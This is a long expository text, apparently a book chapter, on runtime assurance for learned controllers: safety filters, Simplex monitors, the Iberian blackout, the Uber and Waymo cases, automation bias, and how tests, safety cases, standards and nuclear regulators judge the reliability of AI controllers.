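Another form of runtime assurance corrects the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. Engineers describe the safe set with a function h of the process's state x, chosen so that h(x) is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the tank, h is the distance from the fuel to the overfill level. A control barrier function is an h for which some available command always satisfies

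dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. In words, the process may approach the limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h₀ × e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

A safety filter applies this condition to each command. If α is 0.005 per second and the fuel is 10 centimetres below the overfill level, the level may rise by at most 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 metres a second, which allows an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second. If the learned controller commands 0.15, the filter reduces it to 0.05, while a command of 0.03 passes unchanged. At the full inflow of 0.15, the filter starts to reduce the command once the fuel is within 30 centimetres of the overfill level.

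The guarantee assumes that the valve responds at once. If every change takes effect two minutes late, the level rises 18 centimetres between the filter's first correction and any drop in inflow, and the tank overflows just under four minutes after that correction. Reducing α to 0.002 prevents the overflow, but the filter then has to start slowing the delivery 75 centimetres below the overfill level. For some processes and actuators, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

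Filters can also cause problems while keeping the process safe. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can make a system circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. For example, a robot heading for a goal might stop permanently in front of an obstacle because the filter keeps cancelling the controller's commands to move forward.

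### Tests on physical systems

Runtime assurance can look nearly perfect in simulation. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned controller balancing a pole on a simulated cart broke its safety limit in 23 per cent of time steps without a filter and in none with one. The controller performed its task just as well with the filter.

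In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. Their monitor predicts where the robot is heading and switches to a backup controller if the robot would leave the set of states from which it can recover. In 4,000 simulated runs with idealised motion, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead always kept the robot within the limit.

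They then drove the real robot around circles of three sizes, with three backup arrangements, and injected faults into the main controller. The table gives the combined results.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
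| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The simulation left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the backup took over too late. Having the backup look further ahead corrected this, but the researchers chose how far by trial and error, so part of the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. Seventy interventions without a violation are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent per intervention.

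For their last test, they trained a neural network controller to copy a person's driving and ran it three times on an urban track. The backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path triggered the backup. The monitor's lookahead was 0.6 seconds, although 0.75 seconds was the only one that had worked in every earlier configuration.

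Nesti and colleagues tested their pendulum by pushing it. After one strong push, the neural network drove it towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied it and then handed control back. They describe this example but do not give a failure rate. The neural network's slowest response took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds allowed. They also left out a one-step prediction that they say is needed to guarantee stability, because the computer had little time to spare and the problem it guards against had never occurred in their tests.

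Protection also reduces performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier path-following system that was later deployed on a Husky robot. The learned controller worked at almost full speed on one path, but the rules for safe switching led to a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, which kept the system in backup mode for long periods. Filters that make smaller corrections may reduce performance less. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes simulated and robot-arm experiments with a policy deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe examples. On its own, the policy was safe only 41 per cent of the time. The paper's new filter made corrections that were on average 45 per cent smaller than those of the filter it replaced.

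A learned controller may also come to depend on its protection. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a policy trained only with a safety filter performed much worse when the researchers removed the filter. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes during training, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid them. If a policy needs constant correction, the protection must also act often, and each time is another chance for it to fail.

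### Unneeded trips and missing safe states

Designers can make a monitor safer by having it switch earlier, but it will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Jäger and colleagues saw one such false alarm when the robot's software replanned its path and the curve appeared to jump. The false alarm lasted one control step and did no harm, but an unneeded trip at a chemical plant may stop production for a day and require a risky restart.

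Some processes also cannot be made safe by shutting them down. A backup for an airliner has to fly it to a runway, which is much harder than closing a valve. A learned component in such a process might need a backup nearly as capable as itself, which engineers would have trouble keeping simple enough to verify. A second copy of the learned component would share its design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors.

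This problem is especially awkward on an electricity grid, because a power station can reach its own safe state by disconnecting, but the rest of the grid has to keep running without it.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that let the voltage rise too fast for anyone to control.

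Grid voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded.

Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing reactive power that day. When one disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power. The lines that had carried its output then carried less power, so they absorbed less of it too. Both effects raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and more of them disconnected.

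| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes; operators act to damp them |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and smaller ones disconnect; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
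| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses |

The three large disconnections in the table add up to 2,010 megawatts. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load in the blackout, nearly 13 times as much.

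High voltage can damage equipment, so each plant had good reason to protect itself. But many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants disconnected below the required voltage, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Spanish rules also left very little margin, because the main grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods and some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

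Bialek writes that voltages on the main grid stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, after all three disconnections. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kilovolts for one of the trips at 12:33:16, but adds that the loss of generation may already have affected it. The voltage at a plant could also differ from the main grid's. Many plants were connected through shared substations, and EPRI, an American research institute, notes that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side.

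Better automatic voltage control could have stopped the cycle. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was rising and the grid needed more. Several large conventional generators that were supposed to respond to voltage met their targets less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no financial penalty. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade.

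The operators' actions also contributed, though they were reasonable at the time. To damp the swings, they reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, following a protocol agreed with the French operator. This lightened the load on each line and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was within limits, so nothing looked urgent. About 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected. Spanish operators had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. According to Bialek, about half of those in France can connect automatically.

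Load shedding, the last automatic defence, worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, a sign of too little generation. Here, disconnecting customers removed still more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

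These protections were conventional, but monitors around learned controllers could fail in the same way. Suppose a thousand grid batteries have identical monitors that disconnect them at the same voltage. Each monitor may pass its own test, yet together they could disconnect all the batteries in the same second. Their designers would have to test the whole fleet's response, and could vary the voltage limits or add short delays to stagger the disconnections. The panel likewise recommended checking protection settings against the needs of the whole grid. It also recommended switching shunt reactors automatically.

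### Physical limits on the controller

Passive and inherent safety reduce the need for a monitor to act correctly. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, proposed interpretable models with inputs causally related to the outcome as a machine-learning counterpart to inherently safe design. Such models may prevent some mistakes, but they do not reduce the physical hazards in a plant, such as flammable fuel in a tank. Limits on force, speed and stored energy are closer counterparts, because they reduce the harm that any controller can do.

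| Limit | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow fitting in the tank's inlet pipe that halves the greatest inflow | The trip needs 9 centimetres instead of 18, and the operator 68 instead of 135 | Deliveries take twice as long |
| A robot motor that cannot exceed 1 metre a second instead of 1.5 | Less than half the energy in a collision, and less than half the braking distance | Slower work |
| Disconnected rod motors, as in the EBR-II tests | No command can pull out a control rod | Operators cannot use the rods to raise power |
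| A smaller stock of fuel | Less can escape or burn | More frequent deliveries |

The inlet fitting and the slow motor are passive limits, and the smaller stock is what process engineers call inherent safety. A software speed limit is weaker than either, because a software fault or an unauthorised change can remove it. It is still useful if it runs on separate equipment that the learned controller cannot alter.

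Adding physical inertia does not always help, however. Heavy spinning generators slow changes in a grid's frequency without any control system, but the main problem in the Iberian blackout was voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the expert panel's finding that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's even with much more inertia, although some commentators blamed a shortage of it.

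A physical limit can also weaken the backup if both controllers use the same actuator. The speed limit on the simulated microreactor's drums prevents a learned controller from raising the power quickly. If the same drums have to shut the reactor down, they may be too slow, so the reactor needs separate shutdown equipment or drums that can turn faster in the safe direction. Similarly, the tank's designers could use a small motor to open the inlet valve slowly and a spring to close it as fast as the pipeline can withstand.

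## People supervising learned controllers

An automatic override protects only against hazards that its designers anticipated, so companies that run learned controllers also rely on people. The protection a person adds depends on what they can see, how much time they have to act and what they can do.

| Person | What they see | Time to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test car | The road, and a tablet showing the route | Seconds | Brake or steer |
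| Remote assistant for robotaxis | What a car sends with its request for help | Minutes, if the car has stopped somewhere safe | Answer the car's request |
| Control-room operator with an AI adviser | The plant's instruments and the advice | Often minutes or hours | Accept or reject the advice, and operate the plant |

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour (20 metres a second). An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

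The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
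| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It therefore had no record that something was moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane, which would have been a warning whatever the object was. The NTSB notes that classification errors are normal in a system under development. Discarding the positions, however, was a design choice, and Uber changed it after the crash.

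The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for a full second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to take over if the danger was real, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

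The speeds in the NTSB's table imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much slower.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own brake working. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a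 test track with a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's systems on, so this independent protection had been feasible before the crash too.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Drivers in takeover experiments needed about 2.7 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

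The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Watching a video is worse than an ordinary lapse of attention, but Uber had good reason to expect inattention, since she had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. A different operator might have prevented this crash, but Uber would still have relied on someone watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

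### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistants to give its self-driving cars extra information in unusual situations. The assistants do not have to watch the road continuously, because a car sends a request when it needs help.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

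Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early operations and had worked in smaller power cuts. During a large one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

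Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or assistants, but invented figures can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 300 cars each send a request every two hours, or 150 an hour in total, and an assistant needs one minute to answer each one. On average, 2.5 assistants are then busy. If the company employs five and requests arrive independently, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

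Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving. If all 300 cars kept moving, they would send 1,800 requests an hour, but five assistants, taking one minute per request, can answer only 300. Cars that are waiting for an answer send no new requests, so the backlog grows until only 50 cars are moving, sending 50 × 6 = 300 requests an hour. The other 250 are standing still, each waiting an average of 250 ÷ 300 hours, or 50 minutes, for its request to be resolved.

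With ten assistants, 200 cars would still be stopped for 20 minutes each. Preventing the backlog would take more than 30 assistants, 12 times the number the company needs for its average workload. The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut affects every car at once, like a common-cause failure in equipment.

The real delays may have been harder to clear than this suggests. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

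Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If this removed nine-tenths of the requests in the example, five assistants could handle the rest. It would also remove a human check from those crossings. The importance of that check depends on how often assistants had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

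A remote assistant also cannot help with an error that the software does not register. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure and registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### What robotaxi crash rates measure

Waymo's cars have nevertheless had far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on board up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, with extra weight on the districts where Waymo drives most.

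| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes (approximate) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's rates and reductions, and the ranges are calculated from the counts, assuming the human rates are exact. The ranges allow for chance but not for a poorly chosen comparison group. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per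 cent).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal reports for the automated cars and state police records for the human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Chance variation in the crash counts alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent.

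Waymo's rate for these crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it covers only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

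People do not report about half of all crashes to the police, as AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* notes, but robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers therefore have to judge which robotaxi crashes would have led to a police report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to make this judgement and classed 26.8 per cent of a set of crashes as at least possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 per cent. If the same difference applied to Waymo's 64 crashes, the 68 per cent reduction relative to human drivers would shrink to about 60 per cent.

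Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes with human drivers. About 42 per cent of that gap arose because empty cars have nobody inside to injure, rather than from better driving. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they open have fallen about as much as crashes that injure someone. That is a good reason to think most of the improvement comes from avoiding crashes.

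The comparison group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo performs against a sober professional driver. The results measure the cars and their remote assistants together, not the learned controller alone.

None of these figures can establish the rate of rare catastrophic failures. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to tell whether its cars cause fewer deaths, and a fault shared by the whole fleet would be even harder to detect. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year. It would have about 42 serious crashes a year at the human rate and about 2 at Waymo's, or 40 fewer. If a software fault appeared once every ten years on average and caused 400 serious crashes in a day, it would add an average of 40 crashes a year and cancel that reduction. But the chance of three years passing without the fault is e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent,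 and the fleet's record would look excellent until it appeared.

The ranges in the table assume that crashes happen independently, so they do not allow for such a fault. Waymo also combines miles driven with different versions of its software, and a new version might have a fault that the old ones lacked. A fleet-wide failure can also be absent from crash rates even after it happens, because a car that blocks a street without touching anything does not count as a crash.

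### AI advice in control rooms

An operator with an AI adviser keeps the controls and decides whether to follow the advice. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes one such adviser, AROMA-GPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that follows a reactor's changing condition. The tool monitors the simulated reactor and suggests what to do, and its developers rely on a person to make the final decision. The university's account shows that researchers can build such a tool, but it describes no trial with operators, so whether they would recognise the tool's mistakes remains unknown from this account.

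People often follow wrong advice even when they have the information to reject it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple flight simulation with accurate gauges, and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

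Trained professionals can also be misled by a model's errors. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received only correct suggestions scored about 85 per cent on average, while those who received errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. Reactor operators work in crews and follow procedures, so these figures do not apply directly to a control room.

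Advice can improve average performance and still make rare accidents worse. Suppose operators follow all of an adviser's correct advice and 65 per cent of its wrong advice. If the adviser is wrong in 2 per cent of ordinary faults, operators will err in 1.3 per cent of them, which is better than an unaided operator who errs in 5 per cent. If it is wrong in half of unfamiliar faults, operators will err in about 33 per cent of them, which is worse than an unaided operator who errs in 20 per cent.

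The adviser may also use the same instruments as the operator. At Three Mile Island, an adviser trained on normal operation might well have interpreted the rising pressurizer level as the crew did and recommended cutting the injection.

### Conditions for useful oversight

A person can prevent an accident only if they can detect the failure, have enough time to act, have a control that works and still have the skill to use it. If each condition holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones hold, the person succeeds about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If any condition is absent, improving the others does not help.

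A person supervising a learned controller needs some sign of trouble that does not depend on the controller detecting its own error. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the Uber car sounded an alert because its automated system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. When the system later failed, it gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

**The whole response has to finish before the harm occurs**, as with the fuel tank's alarm. In Tempe, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop after the brakes took hold. The operator looked up 1 second before impact, so she could not have stopped it in time even if she had reacted instantly. For a remote assistant, designers also have to allow for how long the car might wait in the queue on the worst day.

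Supervisors need controls that match the size of the failure. Answering one driverless car's request may do nothing if another car is blocking it, but telling the whole fleet to pull over can stop the problem from growing. Supervisors also need a way to act on their own decisions. An operator who rejects an adviser's suggestion, for example, must still be able to move the valve by hand.

**Retained skill.** Remote assistants who answer routine requests all day get little practice at managing a citywide failure, so they need exercises with hundreds of simultaneous requests. Operators with an AI adviser may lose practice at diagnosis even if they handle faults every week, because the answer is already on the screen. The display could hide the advice until they have recorded their own diagnosis. This takes time, so it suits slow faults better than fast ones, but it keeps operators practising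 and makes their judgement a more independent check on the advice.

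## What tests and regulators can establish about a learned controller

The owner of a learned controller has to convince a regulator that it will seldom fail, and the obvious way is to run it and count the failures. Suppose the owner claims that it will cause less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the zero-failure formula already applied to reactors, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 340 years on one machine. One failure during the test would raise the total to 4.7 million hours.

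### Software that is too reliable to test

Two papers made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, considered flight-control software, which must fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Testing one machine for long enough to demonstrate that rate would take over 300,000 years. They argued that running several versions of the program side by side does not avoid the problem, because designers cannot assume that the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence by experiment would take just as long.

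Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If testers start with almost no idea of the rate and see no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 10,000 hours (just over a year) without a failure, a controller has a 91 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one. The chance is 50 per cent for another 10,000 hours and 1 per cent for another million.

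Later Bayesian work examined how much other evidence can shorten the test. Suppose that design reviews make an assessor 90 per cent sure that a controller fails no more than once in 10 million hours. If the only alternative is that it fails once in 100,000 hours, about 75,000 hours of testing without a failure raise the assessor's confidence to 95 per cent. That is under nine years, compared with 340.

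But assessors rarely know what the alternative is. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed a conservative method in 2011, in which the assessor adopts the least favourable prior belief that fits what they can justify. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2020. In the example, the least favourable alternative is a rate just above one in a million hours, because a short test can hardly distinguish it from an acceptable one. The controller then needs to run for about 830,000 hours, or 95 years, without a failure.

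Most of the saving comes from the initial 90 per cent, which is hard to justify for a learned controller. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that engineers can normally trace each requirement through the design to the code, but cannot do this for a trained model. The model's output may also change abruptly between similar inputs, so good results at two test points are little evidence about the points between them. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

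### Parallel units, simulation and retraining

A thousand machines can accumulate 3 million hours of operation in 125 days, but those hours support the claim only if the test conditions resemble those in later use. Testing a thousand fuel tanks from May to September will not show how their controllers perform in frost or with a valve that has worn for five years.

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time would also need 125 days, but the result applies only to the simulated plant. If the simulator leaves out a sensor fault that causes a failure in the real plant every 100,000 hours, the test will not reveal that failure, however long it runs.

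Simulation is more useful for testing rare situations many times. Suppose that the outflow from a tank suddenly doubles once in 1,000 hours. If the controller mishandles fewer than one doubling in 1,000, these events cause less than one failure in a million hours. Three thousand simulated doublings without a failure would support the one-in-1,000 limit with 95 per cent confidence, whereas observing as many in a real tank would take 3 million hours. The owner still needs real records to estimate how often the outflow doubles, and the test provides no evidence about situations that nobody thought to simulate.

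Adelard concludes that developers have to repeat all their testing after a change, even one meant to correct a single weakness. After retraining a controller, they can rerun a library of simulated cases overnight, but building a new record in the field would take years.

Suppose the owner retrains the controller every six months. A fleet of 1,000 machines runs each version for a total of 4.4 million hours, but there isn't enough evidence for the claim during the first four months. Ten machines run each version for only 44,000 hours, too few to rule out failure rates below about one in 15,000 hours. The owner could try to use some of the evidence from the old version, but would need separate evidence that the new one is no worse. A controller that keeps learning during operation never has a fixed version to test, and Adelard thinks assuring one is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

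### Safety cases

An owner who cannot test the controller for long enough can still make a convincing safety case for the whole plant. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use under stated conditions. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, in which 167 people died, and it also requires them for nuclear sites.

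If the plant has an independent trip that fails less than once in 100 demands, the controller can fail once in 10,000 hours without exceeding the limit of one accident in a million hours. To show each of these failure rates with 95 per cent confidence, the owner needs 30,000 hours of operation without a controller failure, or about three and a half years on one machine, and about 300 successful tests of the trip. The owner can then be at least 90 per cent confident in both.

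The safety case has to support the other assumptions in this calculation as well. For the fuel tank it might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller rarely needs the trip | 30,000 hours of operation with the installed version | Retraining, or a customer whose demand varies more |
| The trip rarely fails | 300 tests that include the float | Tests that check only the wiring |
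| The controller and trip do not fail together | A review of their sensors, power supplies, valves and maintenance | A software tool that engineers used for both |
| The valve closes in time | The calculated rise in level, and timed closures | A pipeline that delivers fuel faster |
| The tank stays within the tested conditions | Operating limits on inflow and temperature | Staff who ignore the limits when busy |

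In their joint paper, the three regulators favour this kind of argument. Testing alone cannot give significant assurance of an AI system, so the necessary confidence may have to come from the equipment around it. If conventional components keep every possible output within a safe range, engineers may not need to trust the AI component itself. The regulators are most concerned about systems whose failure would matter and whose output nobody has time to check, such as AI-optimised control and protection.

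An AI application that looks harmless can also increase the demands on a reactor's protection system. In one example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, which then shuts down more often. Each shutdown places a demand on the protection system. A safety case that covered only the recommendation software might miss these extra demands.

Safety cases have failed badly when the people preparing them set out to confirm that a system was safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. The owner of a learned controller that has run for a few years without an accident could easily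 make the same mistake.

To prevent this, British nuclear practice requires two kinds of evidence about computer-based systems. The developer has to show excellent practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors have to examine the finished system. According to Adelard, learned components weaken both kinds of evidence, because good practice in AI development is still hard to define and independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model from outside.

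### How standards grade reliability

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. The table gives each level's limit for functions that operate continuously, and the testing it would need under the zero-failure formula.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed for the upper limit | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
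| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as the tank's trip, the levels are based on how often it fails when it is needed (failures per demand). Level 1 covers rates from one failure in 10 demands to one in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter.

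IEC 61508 prescribes software development methods that become more demanding at each safety integrity level, on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer faults. It does not require software to be tested for 340 years. Its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, addressed AI more directly in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. It classifies an application by how the AI affects safety and by how far existing methods can show that the technology is safe. A neural network that decides when the tank's safety trip acts is in the most demanding category of use. One that only fills the tank affects safety indirectly, by changing how often the trip has to act. The report describes possible methods but sets no requirements, so it is not a basis for authorising either use. In 2025, ISO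 and IEC were still drafting a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

### Where nuclear regulators stand

American nuclear rules mostly do not prohibit AI. The Southwest Research Institute, working for the NRC, compared possible uses of AI with the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules. The findings were published in October 2024, and the NRC's summary is that the existing framework is generally sufficient. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, also called the regulations flexible enough to adapt, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

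The study still found potential gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International reports that many of these guides assume a person will do a task that AI might take over, such as a periodic test. It was also unclear whether operators of an AI-controlled plant would need a handover switch, or training in tasks they no longer performed. The institute recommended designs that detect inputs very different from the training data and stop abnormal outputs from spreading.

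"Sufficient" here means only that an applicant could propose a learned controller under the existing rules. The applicant might still not know what evidence to bring. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. His working group preferred new guidance for particular uses. Its least preferred options included new rules, reliance on industry standards for AI, and leaving everything unchanged.

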